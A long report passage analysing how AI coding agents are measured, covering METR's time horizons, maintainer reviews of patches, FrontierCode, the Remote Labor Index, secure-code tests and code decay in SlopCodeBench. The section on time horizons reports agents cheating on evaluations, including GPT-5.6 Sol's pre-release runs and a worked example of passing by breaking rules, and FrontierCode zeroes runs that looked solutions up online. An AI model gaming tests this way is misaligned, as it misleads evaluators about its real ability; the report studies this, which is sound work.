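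METR's estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, from 2.3 hours to 3.6, while its estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%. METR attributes such changes mainly to the new set of tasks and random variation in the runs, and to a lesser extent to its new testing software. Lower estimates for older models and higher ones for newer models made the trend look steeper. By the new measurements, horizons had doubled every 131 days since 2023 (range 107 to 161), compared with every 165 days by the old ones.

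The starting date makes an even bigger difference. In the revised data, horizons doubled every 196 days if the trend starts in 2019, every 131 days if it starts in 2023 and every 89 days if it starts in 2024. Over a year, those rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17. We can't tell from the data which rate to project forward. The LessWrong post *(Updated) METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* fits four reasonable models to METR's results about equally well, but their forecasts differ greatly.

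Epoch AI also found that progress had sped up on three measures of AI ability, mostly in programming and mathematics. AI companies have worked especially hard on these fields, where automatic checks make it easy to reward correct answers in training. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up as much on work that is harder to check.

METR's latest update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026), adds tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones, along with more open-ended work. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review, says that some abilities are still improving exponentially but that models remain weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

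### Too few long tasks

Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's January set would take a person eight hours or more. METR had timed people on five of those and relied on estimates for the other 26. Cotra reports that Claude Opus 4.6 solved 14 of the 19 longest software engineering tasks at least once, and four of them reliably.

When an agent solves most of the long tasks, the curve crosses 50% near or beyond the end of the data. The crossing point then depends on a few failures, and small choices in the analysis have large effects on it. In March 2026, METR (2026) fixed a modelling mistake, which lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20% but changed earlier ones less. The January figures for the newest models in the table are therefore probably a little high. By May, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

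Cheating makes the time horizon harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol before its release, it detected cheating more often than for any public model it had tested in the same type of scaffold. It said the measured horizon depended heavily on how it detected and treated those runs. METR did this work under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published summary.

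How evaluators count cheating runs can greatly change an agent's time horizon. Suppose that the imaginary agent succeeds honestly in 25% of its runs on 16-hour tasks and gets a passing score in another 35% by breaking the rules. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a horizon of four hours. Leaving them out gives about seven hours, and counting them as successes gives about 40. The 40-hour figure includes work the agent didn't do. But the four-hour figure may be too low, since the agent might have solved some of those tasks honestly if cheating had been impossible.

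### Whether human time measures difficulty

METR's calculation treats the time humans take on each task as exact. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reran the analysis with uncertainty in those times included, which widened the confidence intervals by 14%. METR also averages only successful attempts, which makes a task look shorter if many people gave up on it. Accounting for the failures raised horizons by 28–47%. If the times were all too long or all too short by as much as people typically differ from one another, horizons would shift by a factor of 2.3.

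The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of this analysis. This makes sense, because an error that doubles every human time also doubles every horizon and leaves the growth rate unchanged. But errors that vary with the length of the task could change the trend. If METR gave its hardest tasks to its strongest engineers, for example, those tasks would look shorter than they are, and horizons would have grown faster than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler couldn't test for this without more data from METR.

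Even perfectly measured human times might be a poor guide to how hard a task is for an AI. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 26 AI systems' results on METR's 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which systems solved it, rather than assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time people take. Estimated difficulty rose fairly steadily with human time overall, but was almost flat for tasks that take people between two and 30 minutes.

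For an AI, a typical 20-minute task in METR's set was hardly harder than a three-minute one. A slight improvement could therefore let a system solve many more tasks in this range, making its horizon jump. Nguyen and Fithian conclude that going from three minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although each is a tenfold increase. Some of the rapid early growth in the chart may therefore reflect a modest gain in ability. The recent growth, from one hour to 12, falls in the range where longer tasks were harder.

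Nguyen and Fithian also calculated each system's general ability without converting it into human time. After rescaling, the results nearly matched METR's chart, so METR may be tracking real progress in ability even where its figures in hours are misleading. But human time may stop predicting difficulty, or predict it differently, for tasks longer than about 30 hours, where the data end. It is already a poor guide to difficulty in some other areas. Nguyen and Fithian cite METR's attempt to apply the method to questions about videos, where human time was a weak predictor of whether an AI would succeed.

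### Tidy tasks and ordinary work

METR gives its tasks clear instructions and a definite right answer so that newcomers and agents can attempt them on equal terms. Most jobs are messier, and METR found in its original study that agents did worse on messier tasks. It later found that agents' performance fell substantially when it judged their work as a whole instead of with automatic tests.

Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tries to measure the difference with figures that OpenAI and Google have published about their internal tasks. He estimates the strongest models' 80% horizon on METR-style tasks at 26.7 hours on 1 September 2026. That is 133 times his central estimate for real work at OpenAI, which would be about 12 minutes, and 177 times his estimate for Google, which would be about nine minutes. He adds that OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between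 June and October than the trend in METR's data implies.

The gap is probably smaller than Naam's ratios suggest. He extrapolated the 26.7 hours from the models' scores on other benchmarks rather than taking it from METR's tests. Using 80% success also exaggerates the difference if some of the internal tasks were impossible, an objection Naam discusses. If a quarter of the tasks employees assigned couldn't be done with the information provided, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. When Naam compares the same models on both kinds of task, the ratios are lower, 33 for OpenAI and 41 for Google.

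But Naam is probably right that agents have much shorter horizons on ordinary work. OpenAI reported in November that its models did worse on real tasks from employees than on METR's original set, according to Newsroom America. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude.

METR found similar exponential growth in other fields, though from different starting points. A critic on the news site Transformer argues that the benchmarks in those fields share many of the same flaws, including guesses about how long tasks take humans, unrealistic tasks, and heavy training by AI companies on that kind of problem. If so, their agreement with METR's trend is weaker support than it appears.

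### When the finished program already exists

Agents have completed some projects far longer than their measured horizons. Cotra cites a web browser, a C compiler (a program that turns C code into instructions a computer can run) and a new version of a large game, each of which would take a person weeks or months. The results weren't perfect, but Cotra judged in March 2026 that agents already had horizons of more than 100 hours on extremely well-specified tasks like these.

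Epoch AI's MirrorCode benchmark tests this kind of work by having agents rebuild whole programs from their behaviour. The original program serves as an exact specification for the new one. If the agent is unsure how the original handles an empty file, it can test one. When the two programs give different outputs, the agent knows it has made a mistake and which input exposed it.

A check this complete makes a long project much easier. In an ordinary project, a bad decision on the first day might not cause trouble for weeks, but an agent copying a program can find many of its mistakes within minutes. It can also break the project into hundreds of small repairs and test each one against the original. The work is still harder than hundreds of separate exercises, because a repair to one command can break another. But it needs less foresight than designing a new program, since someone has already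 decided what every feature should do.

In some valuable engineering work, agents can also check their output against an existing program. A bank that wants to move an old system to a modern programming language can compare the old and new versions on millions of past transactions. Agents that do well on MirrorCode might take on much of that work soon. They would have less to check against when building a new product, because the customer may not know what the program should do until they have tried it.

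Even a perfect check of behaviour would miss bad design, such as the split `LOG_WARNING()` message. An agent could put 10,000 lines into one function, and its program could still match the original on every input.

### Longer tasks and the quality gap

Agents need to be able to finish long tasks alone to close the quality gap, because skilled engineers do both large projects and small fixes. An agent that loses track of its plan after an hour can't reorganise a large program, even if it writes tidy individual functions. Agents can now finish longer tasks than before, which is good evidence that they have become better at planning and at recovering from their own mistakes. This also makes it more practical to fix some quality problems, since an agent could do the equivalent of a week of human work removing duplicated code or adding missing tests.

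But longer tasks also give an agent more chances to write something a reviewer would reject. Suppose each hour of human work carries an independent 5% risk of a serious design fault. A one-hour change would be free of such faults 95% of the time, but a 20-hour change only 36% of the time (0.95 to the 20th power). If an agent's horizon grew from one hour to 20 but it didn't get better at design, a smaller share of its work on the longest tasks it could finish would be acceptable. Reviewers would also have to read much more code to find the fault.

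Cotra doubts that the time horizon will remain a useful concept for projects long enough to divide among a team. One of her colleagues has suggested measuring difficulty by how long a large team would need. That might better show how hard a project is to divide, but it wouldn't show whether the finished code was good.

METR could measure quality by finding the length of task at which experienced reviewers accept an agent's work half the time. Its finding that agents do much worse when it judges their work as a whole suggests that this "acceptance horizon" would be shorter than the published one. If both horizons doubled every 131 days, an acceptance horizon one-tenth as long would trail the published one by only about 14 months. If the acceptance horizon grew more slowly, the gap between passing tests and satisfying reviewers would widen even as both horizons got longer.

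## Whether experienced reviewers would accept the work

The most direct way to measure the quality gap is to show agents' code to a project's maintainers and ask whether they would merge it. METR did this in a study published in March 2026. It found that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the patches that passed SWE-bench Verified's hidden tests, even after adjusting for how strict they were with human code. The newest agent in the study is now more than a year old, and agents have probably improved since. But the best agent still scores below 50% on the strictest version of FrontierCode, the benchmark meant to apply maintainers' standards automatically.

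### What four maintainers decided

METR recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, a machine learning library, and one each from Sphinx, which generates documentation, and pytest, a testing tool. They reviewed 296 patches that five AI models had written for 95 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The oldest model was Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the newest was Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that their projects had merged. They did not know which changes were written by humans and which by AI.

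Of the AI patches, 265 had passed the hidden tests and 31 had failed. METR used the 31 failed patches, which covered 27 tasks, to check whether the tests were rejecting good work. A valid patch had failed in only one of those tasks, so METR assumed that the maintainers would also have rejected the remaining patches that failed the tests.

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human changes, though their projects had merged all of them. On average they rated these changes as 90% of the way to being mergeable, so many of the rejections were probably over minor issues that another reviewer would have accepted. METR therefore treats a 68% acceptance rate as a score of 100%. If maintainers accept 34% of an agent's patches, its corrected score is 34 ÷ 68, or 50%.

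After this correction, agents scored 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than on the hidden tests, compared with 35 points lower without it. These figures imply that the agents passed the tests on about 58% of tasks and satisfied the maintainers on about 23%, or 33% after the correction.

The correction rests on only 47 human changes, and METR's error margins leave out that uncertainty. By a rough calculation, the maintainers' true acceptance rate for such changes could be from 55% to 81%. The corrected gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, so the gap is real but its size is uncertain.

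The agents were at a disadvantage because each had a single attempt and no feedback. However, METR made the comparison easier for them by removing leftover debugging files from the patches and telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which they would normally expect a contributor to supply. The maintainers also worked without their usual automatic checks and may have recognised some of the human changes.

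### Why they said no

The maintainers gave a main reason for each rejection: the patch didn't fix the issue properly, it broke other code, or its quality was too low, for example because the code was wordy or ignored the project's standards.

The mix of reasons for rejection changed from model to model. Maintainers accepted only slightly more of Claude Opus 4's work than of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, but on many tasks where Sonnet 3.7 had failed the tests, Opus 4 failed only on code quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on code quality. GPT-5 passed the tests on almost as many tasks as Sonnet 4.5 (61 versus 63), but METR found its code quality substantially weaker than the Anthropic models'.

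That comparison weakens the argument that better models write more maintainable code without special training, because two models with nearly equal test scores can differ a lot in how they write code. But it also suggests that a company can improve code quality without first making its model much better at solving problems.

To see whether the gap was growing, METR fitted straight lines to the scores by release date. The maintainers' corrected score rose 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the test score. But the estimate comes from only five models and has a standard error of 5.5 points, so the difference could be zero. When METR kept only the models that had led the field at release, which excluded GPT-5, the difference fell to 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1. That is compatible with anything from the maintainers' score rising 20 points a year faster than the test score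 to it rising 28 points slower. The result also varied by project, with the gap widening in Sphinx and pytest but not in scikit-learn.

Repeating METR's study with current agents would be much more informative. Claude Opus 5 passes the tests on 97% of Verified tasks. If maintainers accepted the same share of its passing patches as they did in that study, its corrected score would be about 56%. A result near 56% would mean that agents had learned to pass more tests without writing more acceptable code, while a result near 90% would mean that most of the gap on small fixes had closed.

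Larger changes may be harder to get right. In 2025 METR staff reviewed one model's work on 18 tasks and found that none of the test-passing patches they examined was ready to merge. The human-written changes for those tasks averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the later study. METR cautions that the two studies aren't strictly comparable, since the first was small and used its own staff as reviewers.

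### Merge decisions in real projects

Researchers can also count what projects merge. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) examined GitHub pull requests that changed infrastructure code, which describes how to set up servers and networks. Projects merged 78.9% of the human pull requests, 76.3% of those that disclosed an agent's involvement, and 87.4% of those that involved an agent but didn't disclose it.

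The undisclosed agents look better than people only because of which repositories they work in. When the researchers compared pull requests within the same repository, and adjusted for size, date and the tool involved, projects merged the undisclosed agents' work 4 percentage points less often than human work and the disclosed agents' work 10 points less often. The disclosed agents may do worse because reviewers are stricter with code they know an AI wrote, or because people are less likely to mention an agent after reworking its code themselves. METR avoided the first problem by hiding who wrote each patch.

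These gaps are much smaller than the one METR found, but merging is a weaker test than it sounds. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) examined 33,596 pull requests by agents in popular repositories. It found that 61% had no recorded review, and 59% of the rest had reviews only from other agents. Some maintainers may have read the code without leaving a comment. People can also discard an agent's worst attempts before anyone else sees them, which METR's agents could not do.

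Projects sometimes merge code that doesn't do its job. *Merged, Not Measured* tested 30 performance fixes that agents had written and projects had merged. Only 18 delivered the improvement the researchers were looking for, and nine made no significant difference or slowed the program down. Merge rates therefore can't replace careful review as a measure of quality.

### How FrontierCode grades a patch

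Careful review takes time, so FrontierCode's builders had maintainers write down their standards once, in each task's rubric. A patch that fails any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the whole rubric that it satisfies:

score = (total weight of the criteria it meets) ÷ (total weight of all criteria)

Suppose a task gives 70 of its 100 points to blockers, 20 to readability and 10 to type safety. A patch that loses only the 20 readability points scores 80%. Claude Opus 4.8's patch split a `LOG_WARNING()` message, which printed correctly but failed a blocker, so the patch would score zero however well it did on everything else.

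This also means an agent's average score can't exceed the share of its attempts that clear every blocker. A score of 45% therefore means at least 45% of attempts were mergeable by the rubric's standard. For example, an agent that clears every blocker in half its attempts and earns 90% of the points on those attempts scores 45%.

Lu and colleagues also tried to avoid the errors that had made SWE-bench unreliable. If an agent picks a different function name from the one in the tests, a language model can adapt the tests, which would prevent failures like the one over pylint's `get_annotation`. Another check limits which files a patch may change and how much it may add. Whoever wrote a task had to try to cheat its rubric with a lazy solution, then try to pass it with a valid solution that differed from the reference. Lu and colleagues report 81% fewer grading errors than on SWE-Bench Pro.

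Outsiders can't easily check that figure, because Cognition keeps the tasks private to limit contamination. The company also has a commercial interest in the results. It sells the coding agent Devin, and in September it released its own coding model, described in *Introducing SWE-2* (2026).

### Scores on three versions

The versions of FrontierCode differ in their tasks and grading, so we can't measure progress by comparing scores across versions. Version 1.0 appeared in June 2026 with 150 tasks. The top model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 51.8% on all of them, 34.3% on the hardest 100 and 13.4% on the hardest 50. We can use these averages to estimate its score on each third of the benchmark, and do the same for Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model at the time.

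| Model | Easiest 50 tasks | Middle 50 | Hardest 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 87% | 55% | 13% |
| Kimi K2.6 | 79% | 28% | 4% |

The 13.4% figure that drew attention to the benchmark therefore applies only to its hardest third. On the easiest third, Opus 4.8's code already met the maintainers' blockers most of the time.

Version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up the solution online, Epoch AI notes. Its main score averages five attempts at each of the 100 hardest tasks. Version 2.0, released in October, uses tasks from 55% more repositories than version 1.1 and has 43% more blockers. Its reference solutions change 89% more lines. Cognition scored eight models on both versions.

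| Model | Version 1.1 | Version 2.0 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 54.6% | 45.5% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 53.3% | 42.8% | 10.5 |
| SWE-2 | 50.0% | 23.9% | 26.1 |
| Grok 4.7 | 47.6% | 28.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 47.5% | 26.3% | 21.2 |
| Muse Wonder 1.0 | 47.0% | 24.3% | 22.7 |
| Kimi K3 | 44.2% | 17.7% | 26.5 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 43.9% | 19.3% | 24.6 |

Version 2.0 puts more weight on what Cognition calls thoroughness. For example, an issue might describe a bug in one part of the program when a similar part nearby has the same bug. A thorough engineer would look for the second bug and fix both, so under the rubric, the agent should do the same without being told.

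Agents are unlikely to reach 100% on such a test, and perhaps people are too. In 80% of the tasks in version 2.0, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, often because the benchmark's builders found subtle faults in edge cases. Some of the merged human changes might therefore fail the rubric. If skilled engineers scored 68%, the acceptance rate for human changes in METR's study, Claude Opus 5.5's score would be about two-thirds of theirs. There are no human scores on the same tasks, so nobody knows how far behind it is.

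### Why the scores on version 1.1 are so close

The best and worst of the eight models are only 11 points apart on version 1.1, but the same models are 28 points apart on version 2.0. The weaker models hadn't become as good as the best ones, so the small gap on version 1.1 isn't evidence that progress towards mergeable code had slowed at the frontier and let them catch up. Cognition also reports a wide gap on another benchmark between two models that score within a point of each other on FrontierCode 1.1. Claude Fable 5.1 scores 55.8% on Terminal-Bench 4, and SWE-2 scores 27.3%.

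An unreliable grader could also bring scores closer together. If the grader makes mistakes at random, the measured difference between two models is the true difference multiplied by (1 − the false negative rate − the false positive rate). To shrink a 28-point difference to 11, the two error rates would have to total about 60%. A grader that bad is unlikely after so much checking, though smaller errors may explain part of why the scores are close. Differences of a point or two, like the one between Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra, could easily be due to chance.

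The most likely explanation is that the benchmark had too few tasks of the right difficulty. In version 1.0, Claude Opus 4.8 and Kimi K2.6 were only 8 to 10 points apart on the easiest and hardest thirds of tasks, but 27 points apart on the middle third. As models improve, they all pass the middle tasks, and their scores converge because only the hardest tasks remain. Some of those may be genuinely difficult, while others may depend on a preference that no contributor could guess. This ceiling may not be permanent, since agents went well past the apparent ceilings on both Verified and Pro.

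The extra blockers in version 2.0 would widen the differences between models somewhat, because a model that often fails one blocker has more chances to fail. If they were the only change, and each was as hard as the old ones and independent of them, Claude Opus 5.5 would fall from 54.6% to about 42% and Kimi K3 from 44.2% to about 31%. Opus 5.5 did slightly better and Kimi K3 did far worse, at 17.7%. The larger tasks and the demand for thoroughness probably account for most of the difference. Weaker models seem able to meet a maintainer's standards on a small change but not on a larger, less fully specified one.

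Cognition built SWE-2 by training Kimi K3 further, and SWE-2 beats Kimi K3 by about six points on both versions, so the gain from that training carried over to the new tasks. SWE-2 did fall from third place among the eight models to sixth, but that doesn't necessarily mean Cognition had trained it to do well on version 1.1.

Version 2.0 is too new to show a trend. Within version 1.1, OpenAI's models went from 47.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 53.3% for GPT-6 Astra. The leading scores were still rising, but that isn't enough to tell whether progress was slowing.

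### Work that a paying client would accept

In the Remote Labor Index, people judge whether a client would accept an agent's work. When Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 (*Remote Labor Index*), the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. By July 2026, Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports 41.3% for Fable 5.2 in November, and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

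The 240 projects in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* came from freelancers on Upwork, and half of them had taken a person more than 11.5 hours. The agent gets the client's brief and files, and evaluators compare its work with what the freelancer delivered. The agent succeeds if they decide a reasonable client would find its work at least as good. Three evaluators vote on each project, and they agree 94.4% of the time.

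The index covers 23 fields, including architecture, animation and audio, and software is a small part of it. Even when the project is a web app, a client can be happy with how it works without looking at the code. The rise from 2.5% to 41.3% in 13 months is therefore strong evidence that agents are quickly getting better at satisfying people, but little evidence about whether another engineer could maintain what they build.

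Some of the rise came from better test conditions. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the July tests used stronger scaffolds and allowed up to $150 per project for Fable 5, compared with $30 at the start. A second agent also criticised the work as a demanding client would, and the first agent kept revising until the critic was satisfied or the money ran out. The Center found that this improved the results, because agents are usually too optimistic about their own work. METR's agents did not have this help.

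The same organisation tried to replace its human evaluators with an AI judge. It adjusted the judge to match human decisions on earlier models, then tested it on newer ones. The judge passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.3%. It passed 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 8.3%. The judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order.

FrontierCode's AI grader has an easier task, since it compares code with a specific description and doesn't have to inspect a 3D model. But if newer models also get better at writing code that only looks good, the grader could overrate them in the same way. It might need regular checks against maintainers' decisions on the newest models' patches, even if its grades matched their decisions when the benchmark was built.

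An acceptance horizon also looks less useful across different kinds of work, because agents tested on the index didn't succeed less often on projects that had taken people longer. The Center for AI Safety thinks many other things affect whether an agent succeeds, and it doesn't report time horizons for the index. An acceptance horizon could still work within software, where longer tasks tend to be harder for agents.

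An employer may want more than one acceptable piece of work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard the group expects of its employees.

### Security that nobody asked for

Reviewers can easily miss a security flaw in code that works. Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, tested how often agents write such code. They removed the code around each of 150 real vulnerabilities and had an agent rewrite a function, a whole file or a larger part of the project, for 450 tasks in all. The instructions described what the code should do but didn't mention security. One set of hidden tests checked that the code worked, and another tried a real attack on the running program.

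The six agents wrote working code for 73.6% to 91.3% of the tasks, but the best of them, Claude Fable 5, wrote code that was both working and secure for only 25.1%. It did so at all three task sizes for 12% of the vulnerabilities, so avoiding a flaw in one version of a task didn't mean it would avoid the same flaw in another.

In one task, Kimi K3 rebuilt a service that imports uploaded files in YAML, a text format for data. Kimi K3 used the YAML library's default reader, which creates any program object that a file specifies, so an attacker could upload a file that makes the server create harmful objects. The model wrote 33 checks of its own and fixed a bug they exposed. Its code passed all 14 hidden tests of behaviour but failed all four security tests. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a safe reader and passed both sets of tests.

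Agents did best on flaws that a programmer can prevent with a check in the code at hand. They avoided 34% of memory errors, such as writing past the end of a buffer, while producing code that worked. They succeeded on less than 1% of tasks that required keeping private information out of a response. Preventing such leaks depends on knowing who should see what, which the instructions didn't specify. Agents have trouble with unstated requirements on FrontierCode for the same reason.

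Adding one sentence asking for secure code raised GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of working, secure code from 24.7% to 46.2%, and hardly changed how often its code worked. GLM-5.3 and Qwen3.8-Max gained about 16 points each, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro gained only one. So a large part of the failure came from agents not addressing security unless asked, which a scaffold could easily fix. More than half the tasks still failed after the reminder, and the agents remained very poor at protecting private information.

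The 25.1% doesn't show that agents write less secure code than people, because every task came from a place where human developers had made the mistake being tested. Their original code would have failed every security test. *Not All Agents Are Equal* found that agents introduced fewer security smells than people did in ordinary code. A fair comparison would give the same instructions to skilled engineers who had never seen the projects.

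Newer models are getting better at writing secure code. *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports results from a test by the security company Endor Labs, which instructs agents to follow good security practice. GPT-5.6 Sol wrote working code for 67.6% of the tasks and code that was both working and secure for 20.1%. In the same scaffold, GPT-6 Astra reached 82.1% and 34.1%. The secure share of working code rose from about 30% to 42%, so the security gain didn't come only from writing more working code. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest scores of the four models Compagna compared, but more than half of its working patches still failed the security tests.

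## Whether quality lasts in growing projects and working teams

A reviewer judges one change at a time, but every accepted change becomes part of the code that the next one must fit. Suppose each change an agent makes causes later changes to take 2% longer. Few reviewers would reject a patch for that, but after 50 such patches, the next change would take 2.7 times as long as it would have at the start (1.02 to the 50th power).

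When agents keep extending their own programs, the code usually gets worse, and faster than in human projects. A short instruction removes much of that difference. Agents also fail to finish most large assignments in simulated companies. Results from real teams are harder to interpret, partly because many developers no longer want to work without AI.

### Agents that extend their own programs

*SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) makes agents build on their own design decisions. An agent writes a program from scratch, then extends it to meet a series of new specifications. The benchmark has 36 problems with three to eight stages each, or 196 stages in all. At each stage the agent sees the new specification and its existing code, but not its earlier conversation or the tests. The specifications describe only the program's external behavior, so the agent has to choose the internal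 design.

In one problem, the agent builds a tool for searching source code. The first version handles only Python files, and later versions add JavaScript and C++, then searches by code structure, then automatic fixes, and finally Go, Rust and Java. An agent can pass the first tests with code tied closely to Python, but it will have to rewrite much of the program when the other languages are added. Adding each language takes much less work if the language-specific code is kept separate from the start.

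Orlanski and colleagues measure the code's design in two ways. Structural erosion is the share of a program's complexity that sits in functions that are already complicated. It relies on cyclomatic complexity (CC), the number of independent paths through a function, which goes up with every `if` or loop. Each function gets a "mass":

mass = CC × √(lines of code)

erosion = (total mass of functions with CC above 10) ÷ (total mass of all functions)

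A program might have one large function, with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and ten small functions, each with a complexity of 4 and 25 lines. The large function has a mass of 20 × 10 = 200 and the small ones have 4 × 5 = 20 each, so erosion is 200 ÷ 400, or 0.50. If the agent adds a feature by putting ten more branches and 44 more lines into the large function, that function's mass grows to 30 × 12 = 360 and erosion rises to 0.64. If it instead writes the feature as two new functions, each with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines, erosion falls to 0.44, although users would see no difference between the two versions.

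Verbosity is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code, such as an empty-list check that the next line makes unnecessary.

Claude Opus 4.7 shows how the faults build up. Its first version of one program read the user's options with argparse, a standard Python tool for the job. Over eight stages, the model replaced this with its own loop, which handled each option twice, roughly like this:

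```
if arg == "--output":
    output = args[i + 1]
elif arg.startswith("--output="):
    output = arg.split("=", 1)[1]
```

The model gave each of seven options its own copy of these branches and never moved the repeated code into a helper function. The main function grew from 38 lines to 240. Each new copy was a small addition that worked, so a reviewer who saw only the latest change might have approved it.

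### How agents' code compares with people's

None of the 15 models that Orlanski and colleagues tested got through any problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, passing every test at 14.8% of the stages. Each stage also reruns the tests from earlier stages, so one early mistake can make every later stage fail. When only the tests for each stage's new features are counted, GPT-5.5 passed 28.1% of the stages.

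Erosion rose during 77% of the runs, and verbosity rose in about as many. The average cost of a stage more than doubled between the start and end of a problem. But a larger program takes more work to change even if its design is good, so bad design explains only part of the increase.

Orlanski and colleagues also measured 473 open-source Python projects written by humans, at up to 30 points in their histories. Erosion averaged 0.34 in the human projects and 0.68 in the agents' programs, while verbosity averaged 0.19 in the human projects and 0.44 in the agents' programs. Erosion rose over time in 53% of the human projects, so human code tends to decay too, but less often and more slowly.

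The human projects are an imperfect standard because many are mature libraries that several people have reviewed and tidied. The agents wrote new command-line tools and services, and were told only to solve the task. Human engineers might also write some ugly code if they had to build the same 36 programs from the same surprise specifications.

The trend differs between companies:

| Model | Stages with every test passed | Stages with all new-feature tests passed | Erosion | Verbosity |
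|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 9.7% | 21.9% | 0.73 | 0.50 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 11.2% | 26.0% | 0.64 | 0.46 |
| GPT-5.4 | 10.7% | 23.5% | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.8% | 28.1% | 0.49 | 0.32 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 9.2% | 17.3% | 0.70 | 0.43 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.7% | 20.9% | 0.75 | 0.44 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 8.2% | 20.9% | 0.76 | 0.48 |

Erosion fell by a third across four OpenAI models but rose slightly across three Anthropic models, although the later Anthropic models were better at implementing new features. However, an OpenAI model had the weaker code quality in METR's maintainer reviews, which suggests that neither company has a lasting advantage.

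In an earlier test on a smaller set of problems, Orlanski found that Opus 4.6 copied and pasted code, while GPT-5.3 Codex added too many layers of abstraction. Both wrote huge functions that did too many jobs. HumanLayer later tested newer models on part of SlopCodeBench, and Horthy saw defects accumulate.

Asking for better code helps a great deal at first. Orlanski and colleagues gave three OpenAI models a list of bad habits to avoid, such as wordiness and overcomplicated design. GPT-5.5's average erosion fell from 0.49 to 0.21, below the human average, and its verbosity fell from 0.32 to 0.21, close to the human figure. But the share of stages at which it passed every test also fell, from 14.8% to 9.2%. That share fell less or not at all for the other two models, so some of GPT-5.5's drop may be chance.

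The instruction mostly didn't stop the decay. The quality measures worsened by about 1.3 percentage points per stage on average, with or without it. If GPT-5.5's erosion kept rising at that rate, it would pass the human average after about ten more stages. A team could ask the agent to reorganise the code every few stages, as human teams do, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Whether messy code causes the trouble

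Broken code may hinder the next agent more than messy code does. Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agent Debt Is Broken Behavior, Not Messy Code* (2026), an AI-generated article, summarises two studies in which agents solved fewer tasks when they built on agents' code than when they built on people's. In one, CodeThread, the usual measures of maintainability didn't explain the difference. In the other, SWE-Maintain, two-thirds of the agent-built codebases already failed tests of earlier features. When agents' code passed those tests, the researchers detected no disadvantage to building on it.

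If that result holds, teams could avoid much of the compounding by running all the old tests after every change and continuing only when they pass. That is far easier than teaching an agent good design. It would also support the expectation that the quality gap will close quickly, because training can reward an agent for keeping old tests passing.

But both studies measured whether an agent could make the next change. An agent can read a 240-line function in seconds, but a human engineer who has to fix it during an outage can't. As long as people have to understand the code, its structure matters even if it doesn't slow agents down. Tests also won't catch a change that breaks behaviour nobody thought to test.

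### A day in a simulated software company

Unlike most coding benchmarks, *SWE-CoWork* (Xuan, 2026) tests agents on work that nobody has specified in advance. It has 101 assignments in 101 real repositories. Each assignment puts the agent in a simulated company with 26 colleagues, who know different things and sometimes contradict one another or the company's records. The agent starts with a brief handoff note and has to find out what to build, settle the conflicts, write the code and report what it has finished. Hidden tests then grade the code.

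The assignments in *Coding-Agenten scheitern an Rückfragen im Team* (Cornelißen, 2026) are large. The agent has eight hours, and the reference solution adds almost 3,000 lines across 60 files. The handoff note averages about 200 words, and six colleagues hold the key requirements in a typical assignment.

| Model | Tests of the required changes passed | Assignments fully completed |
|---|---|---|
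| GPT-6 Astra | 62.9% | 8 of 101 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 63.8% | 7 of 101 |
| Seed Evolving | 39.1% | 1 of 101 |

An agent can pass most of the tests but complete few assignments, because missing one requirement fails the whole assignment. Suppose an agent has to add refunds to an online shop, and the feature has ten requirements with one test each. Finance wants a manager to approve large refunds, customer support wants an email to go out, and the tax team knows that a partial refund changes the sales tax. If the agent gets everything right except the tax, it passes 90% of the tests but fails the assignment, because the shop can't use the feature.

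Now suppose the agent has ten assignments of this size. It finishes one completely and meets six requirements in each of the others:

| What the agent knows at the start | Best assignment | Each of the other nine | Tests passed | Assignments completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A brief note | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 64% | 1 of 10 |
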